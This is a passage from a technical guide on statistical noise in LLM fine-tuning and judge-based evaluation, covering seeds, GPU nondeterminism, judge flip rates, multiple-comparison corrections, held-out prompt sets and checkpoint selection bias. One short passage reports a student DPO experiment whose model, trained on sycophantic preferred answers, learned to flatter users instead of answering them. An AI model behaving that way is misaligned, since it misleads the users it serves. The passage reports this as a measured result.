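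One effect on accuracy was statistically significant when all 15 runs were compared. Training only on examples with reasoning gave an average of 73.6 over six runs, while adding a second phase that included ordinary conversations gave 66.7 over nine. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a permutation test, which counts how many ways of dividing the 15 scores into groups of six and nine would give a gap at least this large, and got a p-value of 0.0008. However, the runs also used different versions of the data, and when they compared only runs on the same version, p rose to 0.125. Only 16 arrangements were then possible, so this test could hardly have given a clear answer.

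### Where the variation comes from

The seed normally controls the initial adapter weights and the data order, but not the arithmetic on the GPU, which adds variation of its own. After training, the model may sample different answers to the same prompt, and the judge may give a different verdict on the same answers. A team can separate these sources by repeating the work from different points:

| What the team repeats | What can change the result |
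|---|---|
| Judging of the saved answers | The judge |
| Answers and judging, with the same trained model | Also the sampling of answers |
| Training with the same seed, and everything after it | Also GPU arithmetic |
| Training with a new seed, and everything after it | Also data order and initial adapter weights |

The first two repeats need no training, so they are worth doing first. If repeating only the judging produces most of the spread, the team should pay for more prompts or judge calls before more training.

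Changing the seed has no effect if it isn't passed to the code that should use it. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using DPO and 19 other preference-training methods, which the study calls DPO variants, with five seeds each. For 12 of the 20 methods, the final training loss was identical to the last digit under all five seeds. Li traced this to DistributedSampler, the PyTorch component that sets the order of the data. It uses seed 0 unless it is given another, and Li's code didn't give it one. These runs also trained the model's own weights, with no randomly initialized adapters, so each seed repeated the same computation.

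In Li's main comparison, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, which made it look perfectly stable. After Li repaired the code, three seeds gave 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%. Li does not explain why accuracy in the five-seed table varies between seeds for all 20 methods, including the 12 with identical losses. Identical models should give nearly identical answers under greedy decoding, so the p-values from that table deserve some caution.

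A team can catch this fault by logging a checksum of the initial adapter weights and which examples are in the first few batches. Both should differ between seeds. Comparing only the losses isn't enough, because new adapter weights would change the loss even if the data order stayed fixed.

Results can vary even when the seed is fixed. GPUs may add long lists of numbers in a different order each time, and because each addition is rounded, the order slightly changes the sum. These differences can grow over thousands of updates. *AQLoRA* (Islam, 2026) studied a faster way to apply LoRA to models whose frozen weights take 4 bits each. On phi-1.5, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, average accuracy over eight tests had a standard deviation of 0.25 points across six runs with different seeds and 0.24 points across three runs with the same seed.

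Islam had not switched on deterministic kernels, the GPU routines that do the arithmetic in a fixed order, and concludes that the error bars measure the resulting nondeterminism rather than the effect of the seed. Three runs can't establish that so firmly, since they are compatible with a true same-seed standard deviation anywhere from about 0.13 to 1.5. They do show that publishing the seed is not enough to make a result reproducible. Deterministic kernels help someone else repeat a run exactly, but the team can't use them to learn how typical the run was, just as it couldn't learn this from Li's three identical scores.

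### Estimating the noise floor

To estimate the noise floor, the team trains the same recipe $m$ times with different seeds, evaluates each model in the same way, and computes the standard deviation of the results $x_1,\dots,x_m$ around their mean $\bar x$:

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}{m-1}}$$

With so few runs, the standard deviation should be calculated with a divisor of $m-1$ rather than $m$, because the choice noticeably changes the result. Li reports 0.61 points for the three repaired DPO runs, using a divisor of three. Using two gives 0.75.

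Three runs can warn a team that noise is a problem, but they measure its size very badly. If results follow a bell curve and the measured standard deviation is 2 points, the 95% interval for the true value is:

| Runs | True standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 to 12.6 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 7.5 |
| 5 | 1.2 to 5.7 |
| 10 | 1.4 to 3.7 |

The interval for Kirouane and Petrocheilos's 4.4 points runs from 2.3 to 27.7. Underestimating the standard deviation is more dangerous than overestimating it. The estimate is less than half the true value 22% of the time with three runs and 9% with five.

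One of Islam's experiments, for example, added AQLoRA to rsLoRA, a version of LoRA that scales the adapters differently, and compared the combination with rsLoRA alone. After three seeds, the combination was ahead by 0.29 points with a p-value of 0.005. After six seeds, it was ahead by 0.32 points, but the p-value was 0.14. The p-value rose because the first three runs of each method happened to land close together, with standard deviations near 0.06, while the standard deviations across all six runs were near 0.35. Islam remarks that nothing in the three-seed results indicated that their spread was unusually small.

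The example team could afford five runs. Li's DPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA took about six hours each on one H100 GPU, so five would cost about 90 dollars at roughly 3 dollars an hour. Suppose the five win rates are 58%, 54%, 57%, 52% and 56%. Their mean is 55.4% and their standard deviation is 2.4 points, so training variation gives the mean a standard error of $2.4/\sqrt5$, or 1.1 points.

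All five models answered the same 300 prompts, and training with more seeds can't correct for an unrepresentative set of prompts. To include the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, the team averages each prompt's points over the five models and computes the standard error of the 300 averages. If this standard error is 2.2 points, the combined standard error is about $\sqrt{2.2^2+1.1^2}$, or 2.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 60%. The interval is approximate because the sum counts some of the noise twice and the usual factor of 1.96 is slightly too small for five runs. The original 58% was the best of the five runs, and the fair estimate for the recipe is 55%.

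### Comparing two recipes

The noise floor also determines how many runs a comparison needs. For two recipes with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a true difference $\Delta$, Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the number of seeds per recipe as

$$n\gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

As in the formula for the number of prompts, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power. For 90% power, $z_\beta$ is 1.28. With 4.4 points of noise, the researchers would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe for a 90% chance of confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points, and they couldn't afford either. If the example team's noise is 2.4 points, it needs about 10 runs of each recipe for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

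Pairing by seed can reduce that number. The team trains both recipes with seed 42, both with seed 43, and so on, then analyzes the differences within each pair. If seed 43 happens to produce an unhelpful data order for both recipes, the effect cancels. With standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the paired results, the standard deviation of the differences is

$$s_d=\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2-2\rho\,s_A s_B}$$

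so pairing helps only when the correlation is positive. Islam's six pairs of runs make a useful test:

| Seed | rsLoRA | AQLoRA with rsLoRA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 75.40 | 75.56 | 0.16 |
| 43 | 75.29 | 75.61 | 0.32 |
| 44 | 75.27 | 75.67 | 0.40 |
| 45 | 74.44 | 75.75 | 1.31 |
| 46 | 75.11 | 74.89 | −0.22 |
| 47 | 75.46 | 75.42 | −0.04 |

The mean difference is 0.32 and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.54, so the standard error is $0.54/\sqrt6$, or 0.22. With six pairs, the multiplier from the t distribution is 2.57 instead of 1.96, and the 95% interval runs from −0.24 to 0.88. Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated gives a standard error of 0.20, so pairing didn't improve precision here. The correlation between the columns is about −0.2. One would expect this if GPU arithmetic causes most of the variation, because the two runs in a pair then have little in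 common besides the seed number. Pairing by seed requires no extra runs when the team has to run both recipes anyway, but the team shouldn't plan on needing fewer runs until it has seen a positive correlation.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A team that tries many recipes will probably find one that looks better by luck. Li compared 19 methods with plain DPO. If none differed from plain DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be $1-0.95^{19}$, or 62%. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving $0.05/19=0.0026$.

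The method with the highest average, ORPO, scored 53.89% on GSM8K over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.60. DPO scored 49.76% with a standard deviation of 2.27. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.60^2/5+2.27^2/5}$, or 1.05 points, so the gap of 4.1 points is 3.9 standard errors. With this few runs and such unequal spreads, Welch's t-test gives a p-value of 0.013. The five smallest p-values were:

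| Method | Difference from DPO (points) | p-value | Below 0.05 | Below 0.0026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | −11.5 | under 0.0001 | yes | yes |
| ORPO | +4.1 | 0.013 | yes | no |
| DPOP | +3.9 | 0.019 | yes | no |
| AlphaPO | −8.1 | 0.020 | yes | no |
| SPPO | +2.8 | 0.052 | no | no |

Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO after the correction, and it was worse. Holm's method, a less strict alternative, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/19, the next with 0.05/18 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The result is the same here because ORPO's p-value of 0.013 is well above 0.05/18, or about 0.0028.

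Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO, and estimates that five seeds give 80% power to detect a difference of one point. That estimate is much too optimistic. With DPO's standard deviation of 2.27 points, the formula above gives a smallest detectable difference of about 4 points without the correction and 5.5 with it. So although the study didn't show that any method beats DPO, ORPO may well be better by a few points. SimPO may also trail DPO only in small models. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 85.8% and DPO 83.9%, but neither score varied between seeds, so their noise floor is unknown.

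The divisor should include every comparison the team made, even those it doesn't report. A small project can avoid most of the penalty by naming one main comparison before it sees any results and presenting the others as exploratory. Picking the best of several checkpoints by score creates the same problem, which the next section covers.

### Judges that change their verdicts

A judge can also give a different result when nothing has changed. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. For each pair, the flip rate is the share of calls that depart from the most common verdict:

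$$\text{FR}=1-\frac{\max(n_A,n_B,n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

The average flip rate was 13.6%. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 8 of the 29 pairs exceeded 20% with each judge. Most verdicts were therefore fairly stable, and a minority were close to random. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality as a stress test. The order of the two answers also varied at random between calls, so some of the flips may be due to position bias rather than chance.

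These calls used a temperature of 1. Setting it to 0, which makes the judge choose its most probable token, reduced the flips but didn't eliminate them. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a pilot experiment had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 50 Arena-Hard prompts ten times at temperature 0. On average, two repeats disagreed on 6.4% of the prompts. All ten verdicts agreed on 40 of the 50 prompts, and the same model won overall in every repeat.

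In Yagubyan's study, it took a majority vote over 11 calls, on average, to match the verdict of all 50 with 95% probability. That matters if the team wants to use individual verdicts, for example as preference labels for training. For a win rate, most of the flips average out over the prompts, and the standard error from the previous section already includes them. With 300 prompts and a win rate near 50%, that error is 2.9 points. At Yagubyan's average flip rate, repeating every call without limit could only reduce it to about 2.1 points, so the budget is usually better spent on new prompts than on a third or fourth call for the old ones.

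A win rate can stay stable while many individual verdicts change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) varied the instructions given to the Arena-Hard judge. When the criteria put accuracy first, the share of prompts whose outcome changed was 6.7 percentage points higher than between reruns with unchanged instructions, but the overall score barely moved. With a version that asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, the share was 28.2 points higher than between reruns, and the score fell by 4.09. Yorke recommends repeating each set-up and reporting both the overall score and the agreement on individual prompts.

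The most thorough check of a hosted judge is in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026). Zhu and Zhang wanted to know whether a language model can tell from a partial solution to an arithmetic problem whether the final answer will be right. They registered in advance how repeatable the model's judgments had to be. After 52,988 request attempts, two successive set-ups had failed this requirement, and they stopped without answering the question. In the first set-up, the rankings of four solutions from repeated requests in the same period had a median Spearman correlation of 0.40, against a required 0.90. In the second, the judge ranked ten candidates, and agreement between identical requests sent a day apart was 0.78, against a required 0.99.

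In a follow-up experiment, the judge's repeats agreed at 0.805 on the same day and 0.800 across days, so it had not drifted overnight. Changing the provider didn't help, as median agreement was between 0.74 and 0.88 at all four tested. Hosted services batch many customers' requests together, and the batch size can slightly alter the arithmetic. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks, even at temperature 0.

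These numbers come from an unusually hard case. The candidates differed by far less than the judge's noise, and a ranking of ten can change in many more ways than a choice between two. The evidence is also more limited than the large request count suggests, because it comes from 31 usable groups of problems and 100 replayed pairs of requests. Still, Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their calls would have exposed both failures in advance. The example team can run its own pilot by sending 50 comparisons twice before it decides how much to rely on its judge.

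### Hosted and open-weight judges

A team can avoid some of this variation by running an open-weight judge on its own machine. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four such judges with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. When they judged 100 pairs a second time with the answers in the same order, no verdicts changed. Repeatable verdicts can still be unreliable, though. When the answers swapped places, between 19 and 47 verdicts changed, depending on the judge.

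Running the model locally doesn't guarantee repeatability. Zhu and Zhang tried kernels designed to give the same result for any batch size, but the kernels helped only when the server was lightly loaded. Under concurrent requests, disagreement rose 8.4-fold, to about the level of the hosted services. A team that wants exact repeats should run the judge on a dedicated machine and send the requests in a fixed order.

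| | Open-weight judge on the team's machine | Hosted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which model it is | The team keeps the exact weights | The provider may change the model behind a name |
| The same request again | Usually the same verdict on a quiet machine | Some verdicts change, mostly in close cases |
| Re-checking years later | Possible while someone keeps the weights | Impossible once the provider retires the model |
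| Strength of the judge | Limited by the team's hardware | The strongest models on sale |

The team will often choose the hosted judge because it is stronger, and a wrong verdict is of little use even if it is repeatable. The team can also run a pinned open-weight judge on the same answers, so that others can reproduce at least one result exactly.

To detect changes in a hosted judge, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used "canaries", a fixed set of 12 essays that every judge scored at the start, middle and end of data collection. One judge failed all 12 because its provider had withdrawn it partway through the study. Silent changes are harder to spot, since noise also alters some verdicts. The example team could send 30 saved comparisons twice on the first day, and again before each later evaluation. If 2 of the 30 verdicts differ between the first day's runs, 3 differences a month later mean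 little, but 12 would suggest the judge has changed. In that case, the team should have the old and new models' answers judged again in one session, with the requests mixed together.

### What to save

Other people can check the result only if the team keeps the material behind it:

- all the prompts and both models' answers, including any that the team excluded, with the reason
- the judge's full replies, the verdict taken from each, and which answer came first
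- the judge's exact name and version, the provider, and the time of each call, or a checksum of the weights for an open model
- the complete instructions to the judge and the template that turns a conversation into model input
- the decoding settings for the models and the judge, such as temperature, length limit and whether reasoning was on
- the training data, configuration, seeds, hardware and software versions, and the adapter from each run
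- the code that trains the models, generates answers, extracts verdicts and computes the statistics

Text and adapters take up little space. The release for *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) is a good example to follow. It includes the test items, evaluation records, judge prompts, rules for extracting verdicts, judge configuration and software environment, with checksums and commands to regenerate the results. Recording a hosted judge's metadata is also sensible, but it doesn't prove that the judge stayed the same. Zhu and Zhang found that none of the metadata fields their four providers returned predicted how stable the judgments were.

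Saved answers also help a team find its own mistakes. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured their Greek model again, it failed to give its answer in the requested form on 1.1% of questions, compared with the 24% they had recorded earlier. They ran the current scoring code on the old answers and got 24.1%, so the difference came from the new answers, not the scoring code. A default setting in the generation code had switched off the model's reasoning without warning, and four GPUs had spent four hours producing answers under a file name indicating that reasoning was on.

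## Held-out preference data: a student project tested on two prompt sets

In 2025, a student project in CS224R, Stanford's course on deep reinforcement learning, tested A-DPO, a modified version of DPO. A-DPO looked better than ordinary DPO on a first set of 200 held-out prompts, but on a second set of 400, ordinary DPO scored higher, 0.1150 to 0.1125.

The course's project guide, Stanford's *RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, explains how to compute such a score. A reward model scores the trained model's answer and a reference model's answer to each prompt. The prompt counts as 1 if the trained model's answer scores higher and 0 if the reference model's does, and the win rate is the average over all prompts. On 400 prompts, 0.1125 is 45 wins and 0.1150 is 46, so the two methods differed by one prompt.

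Both scores are low because the comparison model was strong. According to another report from the course, *Exploration into RL-based Language Model Finetuning*, the leaderboard compared each submission with a better model that the course staff had trained, and the pass mark was 0.1. The best DPO model in that report won 73% of 400 prompts against the original base model, but only 27.25% on the leaderboard.

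Under the Bradley–Terry model, win rates of 11.25% and 11.5% against the same opponent imply that DPO would win 50.6% of direct comparisons with A-DPO. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 40% to 61%, so the second test provides almost no evidence about which method is better. Comparing the two models directly on the same 400 prompts would have given a margin of error of about 5 points either way. A modest lead on the first 200 prompts would also be weak evidence, because even in a direct comparison on that many prompts, one of two equally good models would have a win rate between 43% and 57% in 95 of 100 tests.

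Chance is enough to explain the reversal, but a gain can also shrink on new prompts if a team repeatedly used the old ones to choose between versions of its model. The course hid the leaderboard's prompts and limited submissions, so students had little opportunity to tune their models to those prompts. A team can test on its own held-out prompts as often as it likes, and each time it keeps the version that scored best, it fits the model a little more closely to them.

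### Building the sets

The example team needs a development set of perhaps 200 prompts for choosing checkpoints, learning rates and values of $\beta$. Its 300 held-out prompts are a separate final set, which it opens only once, at the end.

The team should assign whole prompts, not individual preference pairs, to each set. UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that the course used for DPO, has four answers to each prompt, which can form six pairs. If a team shuffles all the pairs and holds out 10% of them, the chance that a held-out pair's five other pairs from the same prompt are also held out is 1 in 100,000. Almost every held-out pair therefore shares its prompt with pairs in the training data. A model that has trained on "A is better than B" and "B is better than C" can rank A above C without any general skill.

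Different prompts can also be too closely related to go in separate sets. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, had several questions about each source article, so they put all the questions about an article in the same set. This gave them 24 training, 24 validation and 500 test questions. The example team could likewise keep prompts from the same user or template in one set.

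Near-duplicates are harder to find because nothing labels them. *Optimsyn* (2026) uses a toolkit from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute, to search for them in three ways:

- An exact search finds prompts that contain the same continuous passage.
- An n-gram search finds runs of five tokens that two prompts share, and computes the fraction of the test prompt's tokens that those runs cover.
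- An embedding search turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the most similar prompts.

For example, "Explain the causes of the Great Depression in simple terms" shares its first seven words with "Explain the causes of the Great Depression to a child". Counting words as tokens, that is seven of ten, or a 70% overlap. "Why did the economy collapse in the 1930s?" shares no five-word run with either, so only the embedding search could catch it.

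No similarity threshold is right for every dataset. The team can find the closest training prompt to each held-out prompt, sort the matches by similarity, and read the top 50 to see where real duplicates stop. *Optimsyn* removes the duplicates from its validation data to protect the test sets. When training prompts are plentiful and held-out ones are scarce, deleting the training prompt from each duplicate pair is better, and it also keeps the held-out set representative of users' requests.

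The team should run the same search against any public benchmark it plans to report. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the Tülu 2 paper, used UltraFeedback for DPO and TruthfulQA to measure truthfulness, and found that UltraFeedback contained TruthfulQA prompts. A higher TruthfulQA score after DPO could come partly from the model having seen the questions in training.

### Tülu 3's unseen evaluations

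Holding out prompts from the same source doesn't protect against choices that suit that source alone. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, dealt with this by keeping whole benchmarks out of sight. They trained open models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. At each stage they had to choose data mixtures, algorithms and settings. They made these choices using one group of tests and didn't look at scores on the other group while developing the models:

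| Skill | Development tests | Unseen tests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard, DROP | AGIEval English |
| Mathematics | MATH, GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Coding | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
| Following instructions | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |
| Safety | Average of several safety tests | None |

A lower score on the unseen tests doesn't by itself indicate overfitting, because those tests may be harder. MMLU-Pro, for instance, was designed to be harder than MMLU. The relevant check is whether an improvement on the development tests carries over to the unseen ones. If one data mixture beats another by 4 points on the development tests but scores no higher on the unseen ones, the developers have probably chosen it for a peculiarity of the development tests. Lambert and colleagues could not make this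 check for safety because they had no unseen safety test.

A small team can copy the design by adding perhaps 100 prompts from another source, such as questions that colleagues write without seeing the training data. A set this small can reveal only a large failure. Its win rate has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between that win rate and the one on the 300 main prompts has a standard error of 5.8 points. The two win rates would have to differ by more than 11 points for the difference to be significant.

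### Ranking old answers and writing new ones

The team can use held-out preference pairs to check whether the trained model ranks the two existing answers correctly. The team can also discard those answers, have the model write a new one to each prompt, and measure a win rate.

Ranking uses the score that DPO leaves implicit in the model. This implicit reward is $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\,s(x,y)$, where $s(x,y)$ is again the policy's log-probability for the answer minus the reference model's. The accuracy on $n$ held-out pairs is the share in which the preferred answer has the higher reward:

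$$\text{reward accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\big[\hat r(x_i,y_{w,i})>\hat r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Many DPO programs print this accuracy during training. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, distinguish it from ranking accuracy, which leaves out the reference model and depends only on whether $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\ge\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. They consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because the model generates its answers from $\pi_\theta$ alone.

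The two measures can disagree on the same pair. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100, and training changes these to −115 and −105. These are the same changes as in the earlier DPO example, so with $\beta=0.1$ the loss again falls to 0.31, and the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. But the rejected answer's log-probability is still higher by 10, so it is about 22,000 times as probable as the preferred answer. The loss on this pair would have to fall below about 0.13 before the model gave the preferred answer the higher probability.

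Chen and colleagues found that such errors are common. They tested well-known open models trained on preferences, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, and most ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on widely used preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm's validation data, four of these models scored only 40% to 42%, worse than guessing. Answer length explains part of the low accuracy. People often prefer the longer answer, but a longer answer has a lower total probability because more factors are multiplied together. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length raised the four models' accuracy to 53% or 54%.

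The reference model is also partly responsible. If training optimized the DPO objective perfectly and a share $\alpha$ of people preferred $y_w$, the final model $\pi^*$ would satisfy

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and 90% of people preferring $y_w$, the last factor moves the log-probability difference by 22, just enough to overcome the gap of 20 in the example. If only 60% prefer it, the factor moves the difference by 4, and even a perfectly trained model ranks the pair wrongly. The objective therefore accounts for some of the errors, but not most of them. Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would typically have brought the four models to between 93% and 99% ranking accuracy. In practice, DPO rarely corrected a wrong ranking inherited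 from the reference model.

Training can succeed even when ranking accuracy is low. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, while the model was still close to its reference, but moved in opposite directions once the model was too far from it. The pairs contain answers that other models or people wrote. A model can therefore write good answers of its own while giving a higher probability to the worse of two answers it would never produce. It can also rank a pair correctly without being able to write either answer.

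Using the model's own answers for the pairs would remove that mismatch, but *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that the DPO loss would still be an unreliable guide to the win rate. In a small constructed example, one model has a DPO loss of 0.51 and a win rate of 54% over the original model, while another has a worse loss, 0.78, but a better win rate, 67%. The loss depends on how the original model ranked each pair, so correcting one of its ranking errors can lower the loss a lot while barely changing how often the new model writes a better answer. The paper proposes understanding preference learning through win rate instead.

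*Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, also a report from the Stanford course, trained a model on UltraFeedback and on three altered versions of it. In each altered version, another model had written the preferred answers in an exaggerated style.

| Style of preferred answers | Validation loss | Validation accuracy | Win rate over base model |
|---|---|---|---|
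| Original UltraFeedback | 0.60 | 67% | 82% |
| Sycophantic | 0.10 | 76% | 26% |
| Authoritative | 0.21 | 86% | 54% |
| Persuasive | 0.15 | 62% | 40% |

The sycophantic model had the lowest loss but lost about three-quarters of its comparisons. It had learned to tell flattering answers from ordinary ones, and it tended to praise users instead of answering their questions. Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts, so the margins of error are 11 to 14 points, but the gap between 82% and 26% is far larger. The accuracies aren't comparable because each comes from a different set of pairs. The students also used different training settings for the altered versions, so the table can't isolate the effect of style.

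The choice of baseline also matters here. The supervised fine-tuned model already won 82% against the base model before any preference training, so the 82% after DPO on UltraFeedback is no evidence that DPO helped. *Exploration into RL-based Language Model Finetuning* reports a 73% win rate over the base model, with a ranking accuracy that never exceeded 53%. Supervised fine-tuning came first there too, and may account for much of the 73%.

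Reward accuracy is still worth logging because it needs no new answers and no judge. If it stays near 50% even on the training pairs, the team should look for swapped labels or a faulty prompt template. If it reaches 95% on the training pairs but 55% on held-out ones, the model is memorizing. Reward accuracy can't replace the win rate, however. In the example project, a language model marked all the pairs, so high accuracy means agreement with that training judge, including any bias it has.

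### The best of ten checkpoints

Suppose the team saves ten checkpoints during training and measures each one's win rate on the 200 development prompts. Each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Even if all ten checkpoints are equally good, some will score above their true win rate by luck, and the team will pick the one that scored highest.

If $k$ checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error $\sigma$, the winner's score is too high by $c_k\sigma$ on average, where $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten checkpoints $c_k$ is 1.54, so with a standard error of 3.5 points the winner's score is too high by an average of $1.54\times3.5$, or 5.4 points.

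| Checkpoints compared | $c_k$ | Average excess (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 7.9 |

A model that truly ties with its baseline would therefore appear to win about 55% of comparisons. The standard confidence interval doesn't correct for this, because it is calculated as if the team had tested only the winning checkpoint.

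The errors are rarely independent in practice. All ten checkpoints answer the same prompts, so if those prompts happen to suit the new model, every score rises together, which doesn't affect which checkpoint wins. If the errors of any two checkpoints have correlation $\rho$, the excess shrinks to $c_k\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which is 3.8 points for a correlation of 0.5 and 2.4 for 0.8. Errors are likely to be closely correlated between neighboring checkpoints from one run, and less so between models from different recipes.

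Choosing the checkpoint with the best score still makes sense when the checkpoints differ in quality. If their true win rates have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the same as the measurement error, the highest of ten scores will be about 7.6 points above the group's average. On average, half of that gap is a real difference in quality and half is luck. The team has picked a better model than it would have at random, but it can't report the winning score as that model's win rate.

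Lumer and colleagues measured the effect in a project that improved an AI research agent by rewriting its instructions without changing the model's weights. An automated optimizer produced six versions and scored them on the 24 validation questions with a reward based partly on language-model judges. The best version raised the reward from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the 500 test questions, the gain was 0.079, with a 95% interval from 0.051 to 0.107.

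Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap between the validation and test gains to selection from a small sample with a noisy judge. Memorization was another plausible cause, since nearly half the words in the winning instructions were answers to training questions, but those answers earned no extra reward even on the questions they came from. The numbers fit the selection explanation reasonably well. The interval on the test set implies that a gain measured on 24 questions has a standard error of about 0.065. Picking the best of six would then inflate the gain by as much as 0.08 on average, and chance could account for the remaining 0.04. The test gain held up when they repeated the whole optimization with three seeds, averaging 0.107, so the method worked, though much less well than the validation score suggested.

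The remedy is to test the chosen checkpoint once on the final set. Its luck on the development prompts doesn't carry over to new ones, so the new win rate is unbiased and the ordinary confidence interval applies.

### How repeated looks wear out a held-out set

Teams usually develop a model in rounds. They test several versions, keep the best, make variants of it and test again on the same prompts. This inflates scores more than testing the same number of versions at once, because each round starts from a model the team chose partly for its luck on those prompts.

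Suppose every version is equally good, and each variant's error has a correlation of 0.8 with its parent's. The team makes ten variants of the original model and keeps the one with the best score, which is too high by 3.2 points on average. Variants of that model inherit 80% of the excess, and selecting the best of them adds another 3.2 points, bringing the excess to 5.8. After a third round it is 7.9 points. If the team had instead made all 30 variants from the original model and picked the best, the average excess would have been 4.3 points. In both cases, information about the development prompts reaches the model through the team's decisions, even though nobody has trained on those prompts.

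Reusable-holdout methods limit how much each query reveals about the held-out data. Dwork and colleagues introduced the best-known one, Thresholdout, in 2015. Here, a program would hold the final set and answer the team's questions about it. If a model's win rates on the development and final sets agree within a randomized threshold, the program returns only the development win rate. If they disagree, it returns the final set's win rate with noise added and counts one against a fixed limit. Once the count reaches the limit, the team has to retire the set. The team mostly learns whether it has overfitted and very little about the final prompts, so it can ask many more questions before the answers become misleading.

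The method suits large test sets better than small ones. On 300 prompts, noise with a standard deviation of 3 points would raise the standard error from 2.9 to 4.2 points, as much as losing half the prompts would. A hidden leaderboard with a submission limit, as in the Stanford course, is a cruder way to restrict what developers learn, but it doesn't make each score less precise.

A written rule is enough for the example team. Before it opens the final set, the team records which checkpoint it will test, which judge and instructions it will use, and which number is the main result. If the team changes the recipe after a disappointing result, those 300 prompts become development data, and the next final test needs new ones. Judging the new answers costs only a few dollars, so the main expense is finding good prompts. Reusing human labels causes the same problem, so the team needs separate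 labels for tuning the judge's instructions and for correcting its errors.

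## Testing the judge: a 2026 audit of 21 models

A fresh final set keeps the team's own choices from biasing the win rate, but the judge still gives every verdict on that set, so the team has to test the judge too.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran the largest test of this kind so far. In March and April 2026, they used 21 models from nine providers as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. The models ranged from Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge compared pairs of answers from three benchmarks:

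- MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons of open-ended answers, labeled with human preferences or ties.
- JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs, mostly on tasks such as mathematics and coding, labeled by which answer is correct.
- RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

Norman and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0. They also switched off or limited built-in reasoning to make the models comparable, so the same models might do better with reasoning on. Providers have since released newer models, including all the hosted judges in the earlier price table. The example team can reuse the audit's tests, but it has to run them on its own judge.

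### Agreement beyond chance

Developers usually validate a judge by counting how often it agrees with human labels. Some of that agreement is luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater kept the same proportion of each label but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

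Suppose a human and a judge each accept 85% of 200 answers, and agree on 85% of them:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Human accepts | 155 | 15 |
| Human rejects | 15 | 15 |

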